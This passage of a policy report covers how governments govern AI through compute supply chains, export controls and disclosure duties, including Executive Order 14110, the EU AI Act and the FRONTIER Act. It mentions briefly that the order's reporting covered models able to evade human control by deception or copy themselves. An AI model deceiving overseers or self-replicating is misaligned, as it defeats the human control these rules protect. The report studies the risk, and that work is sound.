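# Supply-chain control and information disclosure in AI governance: how governments tie compute and model access to security

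## The AI supply chain and the powers a government holds over it

A government can influence artificial intelligence (AI) without a general law on the subject by controlling the supply chain or requiring information disclosure. Supply-chain control means deciding who may buy, sell or rent what AI developers need, above all specialised computer chips. Disclosure rules oblige companies to report what they build, whom they sell to and what goes wrong. The United States has used executive powers for these purposes more than other countries have, mostly under statutes that Congress wrote for other reasons, such as wartime production or sanctions. How far those powers reach depends on the steps that turn a chip into an AI product and on who carries them out.

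### From the chip to the product

Training and running an AI model means repeating simple arithmetic an enormous number of times, and the processing power this takes is called compute. Most compute comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first developed for drawing images, which carry out many calculations at once. The American company Nvidia dominates GPU design. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) put its share of the market for data-centre GPUs above 90 per cent. That figure is now dated, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) still describes Nvidia as the world's leading AI chipmaker.

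Nvidia designs AI chips but does not manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to print circuit patterns on silicon. These machines are the narrowest part of the supply chain because only the Dutch company ASML builds them, and they took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts think a manufacturer could make high-end chips without ASML's machines, though considerably less efficiently.

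Manufacturers then mount the chips in servers, and operators install the servers in data centres. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues used a cluster of 20,000 chips as their example of an AI supercomputer. An Nvidia server with eight chips draws about 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of that size needs 2,500 servers and more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, storage and networking. Buildings for such clusters can cover several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars. The same paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023.

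Few developers own all the chips they use. Most rent time on them from cloud providers, a business dominated by a handful of large companies. The customer sends instructions over a network and receives results, while the chips stay in the provider's data center. This arrangement, called remote access, matters for export law because a company can use a chip that it could not lawfully import.

Developers train models on text, images, recordings and computer code, much of it from the public internet, and on examples that paid workers label or write. No one controls the supply of data to the degree that ASML controls the supply of lithography machines. A training run feeds the data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. The result is a file that may have taken tens of thousands of chips to produce, but a copy runs on relatively few, and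 anyone who obtains the file can copy it again.

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can then download and run these open-weight models. Others keep the weights and sell access through an interface. A customer's software sends a request, and the developer's servers run the model and return the answer. A developer that sells access can see how customers use the model and can close an account, but one that publishes the weights gives up both abilities permanently. Firms downstream of both kinds of developer build chatbots, coding tools, medical software and other products. These firms are far too numerous to serve as a chokepoint, whereas the makers of frontier models, the most capable general models at a given time, numbered only in the tens in 2024.

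In the AI supply chain, a few companies dominate lithography, fabrication and chip design. Cloud rental and frontier development are somewhat less concentrated, and many companies supply data and finished products.

### Control and knowledge

A government may want control over the AI supply chain, meaning the ability to deny supply or attach conditions to it, and knowledge of who is doing what within the chain. Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) gives the standard account of how a state gets either one from a commercial network it did not build. Drezner's *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2020) condenses their idea into a definition, in which an actor exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over the others in it.

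Farrell and Newman argue that, over time, networks concentrate in a few hubs. Newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has many connections, a service often grows more valuable as more people use it, and large operators have lower costs. Once a few hubs carry most of the traffic, no single firm can easily leave. Companies build the hubs for profit, but a state with legal authority over a hub can use it against an adversary. It can read what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch everyone else. It can also cut the adversary off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

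They distinguish this from two older ideas of economic power. A state with a large home market can threaten to close it, and a state that is another's only supplier can threaten to stop selling. A state's power over a hub instead affects dealings between third parties, who may not want to trade with that state at all.

The state needs both jurisdiction over the hub and domestic law that lets it use the hub in the way it wants. The article's two cases show why both matter. In financial messaging, the system through which banks instruct each other to move money, the United States and its allies together had the jurisdiction and the legal tools to obtain data and to exclude other countries' banks. On the internet, the United States could oblige American companies to hand over information (the panopticon), but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that other states be cut out of the network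 (the chokepoint).

The theory fits AI chips reasonably well, though not perfectly. Farrell and Newman tested it on finance and the internet, and they mention supply chains only as an area where anecdotal evidence suggests the same pattern. They also exclude ordinary commodities with many suppliers, which rules out most training data. The chip industry's hubs are spread across several countries, with Nvidia in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. When hubs fall under several jurisdictions, according to the article, states must act together to get the full benefit. Targeted states also look for alternatives. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the world's submarine telegraph cables, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless.

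### Why chips are easier to govern than data or ideas

A state could in principle apply pressure to any input to AI. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the best target because of four properties.

Compute is detectable because a large cluster needs land, permits, cooling and a lot of electricity, and most such sites are visible in satellite images. It is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. While one user occupies a chip, nobody else can use the same processing time. Data and algorithms are not excludable once they are public. The paper's example is the American government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method that, as an idea, was easy to copy.

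The property that lawyers have found most useful is quantifiability. Officials can count chips and look up their speed. American export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance: the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A training run has a measure of its own, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, or FLOP. The two connect through a simple product:

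training compute ≈ number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds of training

A developer that runs 20,000 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40 per cent of full speed for 90 days uses roughly 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of compute. An official who knows what a cluster contains can therefore estimate the largest model its owner could train in that time, and a legislature can write a compute threshold into a rule. Talent cannot be measured this way, and the available measures, such as citation counts, are poor.

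The last property is the concentration of supply that the previous pages described. Sastry and colleagues rate each input, and the trained model that results, on all four:

| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
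| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These are the judgements of nineteen authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI at the time, and are not based on measurement. The authors concede that their focus on deep learning, a branch of AI that uses a lot of compute, biases the analysis towards concluding that compute matters. Still, the ordering is hard to dispute. Trained models, in the bottom row, are difficult to detect or measure, but few organisations can make a leading one, so a government that wants to examine frontier models has only a few companies to approach.

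The paper also explains why a government would intervene this early in the chain, even though most product regulation applies only once a product exists. Running a copy of a finished model takes little compute, and thieves or foreign governments may be running some copies, so a regulator that waits for deployment may never find them all. Before training, however, the developer still needs many chips in a few places.

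Officials who find a data centre still do not know what models it runs, since most data centres mix AI with other work. To learn more, they need the owner to monitor customers and report on them, which reduces privacy somewhat. Operators can hide data centres underground or inside other industrial sites, although nobody had shown this for an AI supercomputer when the paper appeared. Developers may learn to spread training over many sites. Better algorithms let them reach the same capability with fewer chips, and some narrow but dangerous models never needed many. Each of these problems makes it harder to infer capability from chips, and the whole approach depends on that inference.

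### The powers already on the books

Farrell and Newman's second condition was domestic law, and US law gives the executive an unusually large number of powers. The table lists six that it can use without a new statute from Congress.

| Power | Whom it reaches | What it can compel | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555) | Any person or company under US jurisdiction | Reports, records, inspections and sworn testimony, by regulation or subpoena | The inquiry must serve the Act, which includes studies of the defence industrial base, and must have a defined scope and purpose; confidential information has protection; criminal penalties stop at $10,000 and a year in prison; the power expires unless Congress renews it |
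| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (50 U.S.C. 1701 and following) | Anyone under US jurisdiction who deals in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest | A halt to transactions, or conditions on them; records and reports | The President must declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and renew it yearly; personal communications and informational materials are exempt |
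| Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. 4801 and following) | Exporters; holders of US-origin goods, software and technology abroad; makers of some foreign goods that depend on US technology; Americans who support certain military uses abroad | A licence before shipment or transfer, with conditions and record-keeping | There must be a controlled item or a listed activity; published technology generally falls outside; a sale between Americans at home is not an export |
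| Defence supply-chain-risk statute (10 U.S.C. 3252) | Suppliers and subcontractors for the Defense Department's national security systems | Exclusion from those purchases | Officials must find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must notify Congress |
| Civilian and defence supply-chain-risk statute (41 U.S.C. 4713) | Suppliers of information technology to any executive agency | Exclusion from the agency's purchases | Similar written findings; the supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond; a court can review the decision |
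| Ordinary contracting power | Companies that want the government's business | Whatever lawful terms they accept, such as testing, disclosure or notice of incidents | A company can decline to bid; procurement law requires competition; the terms bind nobody outside the contract |

Section 705 is the only one of the six powers whose sole purpose is to collect information. The others produce it as a by-product, as when an applicant for an export licence has to name the buyer or a bidder has to answer the agency's questions. Section 705 also reaches furthest into a purely domestic business, but it only obliges a company to answer. None of the six, on its face, gives the President a general authority to forbid an American company to train a model at home or to sell it to American customers. That gap is a large part of why American measures tend to work through border controls, government purchasing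 or demands for information.

The Defense Production Act dates from 1950 and covers much more than information. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes its three surviving parts. Title I lets the President require companies to accept federal orders and fill them first. Title III authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains the general provisions, including section 705.

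Any reporting duty that rests on the Act is vulnerable in practice because most of the Act, including section 705, expires unless Congress extends it. Congress moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026 in December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least two lapses in forty years, the most recent from October to November 2025.

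The Defense Production Act's expiry date then moved again, as part of a stopgap spending law that President Trump signed on 2 September 2026. According to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), the law funds agencies until 11 December and extends a broad range of expiring authorities. A draft of the extensions from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) includes a section for the Act, next to others that run to 11 December. In early December, the law firm Akin reported in *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) that the White House budget office was preparing for another stopgap, to 31 March. A separate bill would extend the Act until September 2031 and limit the priority orders of Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but as of August the Senate had no companion bill.

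### The measures so far

Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) finds in *What's In A Name?* that the order has little immediate legal effect. For now, the new term has the same meaning as the old one in federal statute. The order places no duty on private parties, carries no penalty and leaves earlier regulations and contracts unchanged.

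One provision gave the President's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a statutory definition of "super intelligence" and to assess whether it should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI. Only Congress can adopt the proposal. If it did, every law that uses the existing definition could cover more or fewer products.

The main executive measures from October 2023 to early December 2026 are below, in chronological order. Titles of executive orders are from the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

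- 17 October 2023: The Commerce Department tightens its year-old controls on exports of advanced chips to China.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, the basis for reporting duties on large training runs.
- 29 January 2024: Commerce proposes that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers.
- 15 January 2025: Commerce publishes the AI Diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some model weights.
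- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office.
- 23 January 2025: Executive Order 14179 calls for an AI action plan and a review of measures taken under the revoked order.
- 13 May 2025: Commerce announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion rule.
- 23 July 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan, and Executive Order 14319 sets conditions for the language models that agencies buy.
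- 24 November 2025: Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), starts a federal programme to apply AI to scientific discovery.
- December 2025: The administration agrees to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.
- 11 December 2025: Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), seeks to curb state AI laws.
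- March 2026: The Defense Department designates Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply-chain risk.
- 2 June 2026: Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for government review of certain frontier models before release.
- 29 September 2026: Executive Order 14434 changes the official vocabulary, and six technology companies sign a voluntary White House accord on controls and audits for frontier models.
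- 16 November 2026: Commerce issues an interim rule on Chinese developers' remote access to restricted chips in overseas data centres.
- 23 November 2026: Commerce places Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, and six other Southeast Asian firms on the Entity List, its register of foreign parties subject to special licence requirements.

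## Reporting duties for large training runs

A legislature or agency sets a compute threshold, and a developer whose training run uses more arithmetic operations than the threshold must give the government or the public information about the model. Developers choose the size of a model and the amount of data in advance, so they usually know before a run starts whether it will exceed the threshold. The US government began collecting reports on this basis in 2024 and abandoned the scheme a year later. The European Union and several American states now have their own thresholds.

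### Estimating the size of a run

The usual estimate comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are mainly the model's weights, and a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

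The table applies the estimate to two training runs with the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B models. The EU threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. An executive order first set the US threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and state laws have since copied it.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Share of EU line | Share of US line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% | 6% |
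| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% | 38% |

The smaller model is below both thresholds. The larger one is well above the European threshold but well below the American one. At the speed assumed earlier, a cluster of 20,000 chips would finish the larger training run in about 55 days. The same cluster would take about 145 days to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

The estimate needs adjusting for some newer models. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula should include only the parameters used on each token. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, adds operations not captured by counting the tokens in the training text. The American thresholds count an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 16-bit numbers, whereas total processing performance, the export-control measure, weights operations by bit length. A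 developer that switches to shorter numbers can therefore run more countable operations on the same chips without necessarily getting a better model.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's October 2023 order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports on "dual-use foundation models". These are general models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control by deception. A model qualifies even if its developer has added safeguards meant to block such uses.

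Nobody can fully check a model for these abilities before it exists. Section 4.2 of the order therefore used technical lines, which applied until Commerce set its own:

- any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, with more than 10²³ operations;
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with network links above 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training.

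The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one because biological models can be scientifically powerful at a much smaller size than chatbots. ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, which is ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one.

The cluster threshold corresponds to about 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of full speed, such a cluster would reach the general threshold for training runs, 10²⁶ operations, in about a month. An official who knew where the qualifying clusters were would therefore know most of the places where a qualifying run could happen quickly.

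Developers had to disclose any current or planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, what physical and digital security protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Until the government issued guidance on such tests, the reported results had to cover biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility of a model copying itself. Cluster owners had to report the location and total computing power of each cluster.

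BIS, the Commerce office that also runs export controls, proposed a permanent procedure in September 2024. Under the text in the Federal Register (2024), a company would send an email each quarter, by 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, listing any qualifying run or cluster planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with detailed questions. The company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete a deficient filing and seven days to clarify an answer. A company whose qualifying activity had ended would still have to confirm this for seven quarters.

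The proposal kept the reporting threshold for models at 10²⁶ operations. For clusters, it raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre, which matters if developers spread training over several sites. A separate survey would cover biological models. The duty to report would apply to American citizens, permanent residents, companies and their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States, so a Chinese company training a model in China would not have to report.

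BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that compliance would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours each for 15 companies. BIS also acknowledged that the 10²⁶ threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so the reports would mainly cover plans and the next generation of models.

### What companies reported

The quarterly rule never took effect, but some reporting did happen. On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models, and it later confirmed in a notice that it had collected information this way. The White House also announced in January 2024 that Commerce was already requiring reports. The law firm Mayer Brown connects that statement with the survey in *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024).

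BIS has not published the answers or the respondents' names. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the legal basis for the survey, forbids the government to disclose confidential business information unless the President decides that withholding it would harm national defence. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether companies answered fully, whether BIS checked the answers, or whether the survey changed any official decision.

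President Trump ended the reporting scheme on 20 January 2025, when he rescinded Biden's order, along with other Biden measures, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. By the estimates of the research group Epoch AI, the first publicly known models above the scheme's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, including xAI's Grok 3, came out the following month.

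The revocation removed the President's instruction to collect reports, but section 705 and BIS's general survey rules remained. A later administration could send another survey without a new statute, as long as Congress keeps the Act in force.

### Did the order stretch the Defense Production Act?

Critics thought the reporting duty had little to do with defence production. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, noted that Biden relied on "a Cold War–era law" for testing and reporting requirements. Congress wrote that law, the Defense Production Act, so that the government could obtain military supplies. Testing whether a chatbot can copy itself looks more like product safety, and Congress has passed no general law on AI product safety. Many of the companies also developed their models mainly for civilian customers.

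In its 2024 notice, BIS tied each kind of information to the defence industry. It argued that manufacturers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software were already using AI, so the government needed to know how many American companies could supply advanced models. It wanted test results because an unreliable model could cause accidents in military equipment, and security details because an enemy could disable or manipulate a model. It also argued that the defence industry had to prepare for adversaries who use these models.

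The text of section 705 favours BIS because it expressly allows the government to gather information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence, which the Act defines to include homeland security. The law firm Skadden (2024) also reads the statute as having already given BIS authority to conduct industry surveys, and says the proposal would have made this one ongoing and periodic.

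A single survey of AI developers therefore seems legally secure. A permanent reporting system is easier to challenge, particularly because BIS's proposed rule would have let it ask for any information about a model's safety or about risks to national security, beyond the topics the rule listed. That is hard to reconcile with the requirement that an inquiry under section 705 have a defined scope and purpose. The Supreme Court made such a challenge easier in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. No court ruled on the AI reporting duty before it ended.

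### The European Union's notification duty

The EU's reporting duty comes from the AI Act, which was written specifically for the technology. Under the Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it. A developer planning a large enough run may therefore have to notify the Commission before training ends.

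A model above the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. The provider can submit evidence that the model poses no such risk despite its size, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as training data quality, capabilities and number of users. It can change the threshold as technology develops.

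Documentation duties apply more widely. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical records, including the model's design, training process and compute used, and give them to the Commission's AI Office on request. They must also publish a summary of their training data and supply documentation to firms that build on their models. Developers that publish their weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of these duties unless the model carries systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

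These duties began on 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and has since issued its first binding requests for information. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. A provider that refuses or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By comparison, the maximum fine for defying a survey under the Defense Production Act is $10,000.

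Besides requesting information, the Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it and can require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Neither the 2024 survey nor the proposed BIS rule gave American officials similar powers.

### State disclosure and audit laws

California, New York and Illinois have filled part of the gap left by the federal revocation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. These developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

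The nearest equivalent to the old federal reports is a summary that large developers must regularly send to California's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. It covers their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including models that the public cannot yet use. BIS would have required companies to announce training runs in advance, but the California law does not.

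New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It adds a supervisory office in the state's Department of Financial Services, where large developers must file ownership information. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which adds outside audits to disclosure. Without an audit, a published framework is a company's own account of its conduct.

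A similar bill failed in Utah. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that HB 286, which also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the state Senate. In February the White House had written to the Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back next session.

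The administration has also tried to weaken existing state laws. Its December 2025 order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), none of the main federal attempts to override state laws over the past year has been a statute.

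### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could replace the state laws, and the most developed proposal for doing so is the FRONTIER Act. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the draft's main requirements for frontier models as transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into 11 bills and introduced the FRONTIER Act separately on 23 July.

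The bill, as it appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), combines a compute threshold with tests of a company's size. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heavier duties depend on what a developer and its affiliates have earned and spent over the previous three years:

| Developer | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
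|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a risk framework; pay for a yearly independent audit of compliance |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

The spending test covers some companies that California's revenue test would miss, such as a well-funded laboratory that has only begun to sell products. But a company must pass both tests to be covered, so a laboratory that spends $5 billion and sells nothing falls outside even the lower tier.

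The yearly audit covers whether a developer follows its own framework. The verification organisation has the harder job of judging whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is the risk that the model materially contributes, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This definition of acceptable mitigation allows a more useful model to carry more risk, and the verifier must weigh benefits against risk without an agreed unit for either. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

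Officials could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, and would have to review them at least every two years, considering factors such as improvements in algorithms and hardware. Raising a threshold keeps the list of covered companies short as training runs grow. It doesn't address dangerous models that companies have learned to train with less compute, because covering those would require a lower threshold.

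Lawmakers have fought mostly over the bill's effect on state law. Section 9(b) of the July text would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date, but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version in which stricter state laws would stay in force permanently.

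Industry would lose much of what it hoped to gain from such a law. At a debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued for one national standard, saying that differing state rules burden smaller businesses most. Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. A federal minimum could satisfy both only if it were strict enough that states saw little reason to add to it.

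The bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. By early December Trahan was considering going ahead without him, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. Her new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Any bill that Congress does not pass before the session ends in early January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a House and Senate with Democratic majorities.

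### Is compute a good proxy for risk?

All these thresholds are based on the assumption that models trained with more compute are more likely to be dangerous. Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, disputes this in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so governments that set a fixed threshold overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. Smaller models have repeatedly outperformed larger ones because of better data and training methods. If governments do use thresholds, she wants them to adjust the thresholds over time and use other measures of risk as well.

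In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that competed with leading American ones. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is only a third of the EU reporting threshold and about 3 per cent of the American one. DeepSeek also built its widely used R1 reasoning model on V3.

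Distillation makes the compute count even less informative. A developer can train a small model on a large model's outputs, giving it some of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. The Commission's 2025 guidelines partly address this by counting the compute a provider uses to generate synthetic training data. But a company that copies a rival's model through an ordinary customer account cannot know how much compute the rival used.

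Developers can also improve results after training by letting a model work longer on each question. A model performs about two operations per parameter for every token it writes, so a 70-billion-parameter model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations. This is far less than a training run uses, and it doesn't count toward any training threshold. Thousands of such attempts at a hard problem can still produce answers that the model would rarely reach in one short attempt.

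Even within one company, newer models do not always use more training compute. In *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, despite being more capable. OpenAI had found that it could gain more from additional reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from making the initial training run larger again. OpenAI did not publish the compute figures, and Epoch AI expected the next generation to use more compute again. If the estimate is right, a regulator that ranked the two models by training compute alone would have wrongly judged GPT-5 to be the less capable one.

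Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the case for governing compute described earlier, and Leonie Koessler answer such criticism in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy and should not decide on its own what precautions a developer must take. They defend it as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look through notification, testing and risk assessment. Compute suits that purpose because it correlates with capability across the whole range of models, developers can calculate it before training, and outsiders can check it against chips and electricity. Testing for dangerous abilities gives better information but can't be done until there is a model to test.

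How much Hooker's objection matters therefore depends on what a threshold triggers. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, a few hundred hours of paperwork would do its developer little harm, but a ban or a long delay would do a lot. The thresholds in current laws mostly trigger notification, publication, testing and audits, which is close to the use that Heim and Koessler recommend.

Their reply is weaker on dangerous models that stay below the threshold, because the threshold does not select those models for further scrutiny. The problem grows with time. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in two years. A fixed threshold therefore misses some models that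 would once have been exceptional. It also covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional, because the largest runs keep growing.

Lawmakers can reduce the number of missed models by letting officials designate models below the compute threshold, as the EU does, or by lowering the threshold for a dangerous field, as Biden's order did for biology. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan instead propose regulating companies based on features such as total spending on AI research, regardless of how much compute a particular model used. A developer that spends billions of dollars would then remain covered when it releases a small but powerful model. The approach would still miss a small company that distils or fine-tunes someone else's model. The 2026 executive order on frontier models relies on tests of cyber capability instead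 of compute.

### What governments can do with reports

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), by Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, notes that developers know far more about their models than anyone else does. If they share safety-critical information, governments can write more targeted rules and other developers can make better decisions about shared risks. But a company that discovers a new danger has commercial and legal reasons to keep quiet, even though the information may be useful to several competitors. The paper therefore proposes reporting to government, industry and civil society, with arrangements to protect sensitive material.

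BIS wanted to use reports on planned runs to judge whether the defence industry would have enough suitable models, and whether the government should stimulate their development. Security reports would help it identify models safe enough to build into military products. Test results on biological weapons or hacking would help it identify where the country needed better defences, or where a developer needed stronger protection against theft.

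Reporting duties work only if the government has staff who can understand the answers and notice what is missing. A company's red-team results depend on how hard its testers tried, so a reassuring report may only reflect weak testing. The proposed BIS rule allowed follow-up questions but provided for no inspections or independent tests, although section 705 permits inspections. The EU can evaluate a model directly, and the FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers access to unredacted company records.

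Officials also need legal authority to act on the dangers that developers report. Suppose a developer had told BIS in 2024 that its unreleased model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. BIS could have asked more questions and alerted other agencies, but section 705 gave it no power to stop the release. The European Commission can now restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

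## Export licences for chips and for renting them remotely

An export licence requirement lets officials block a sale, which a reporting duty does not. But it applies to goods that cross a border or change hands, and a company can use a chip without receiving it. For several years, Chinese companies used chips they could not buy by renting them in other countries, until BIS issued a rule against this in November 2026.

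### When a chip needs a licence

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act. The regulations cover some foreign goods made with American technology, including the chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia, so a sale from Taiwan to Malaysia can need a US licence.

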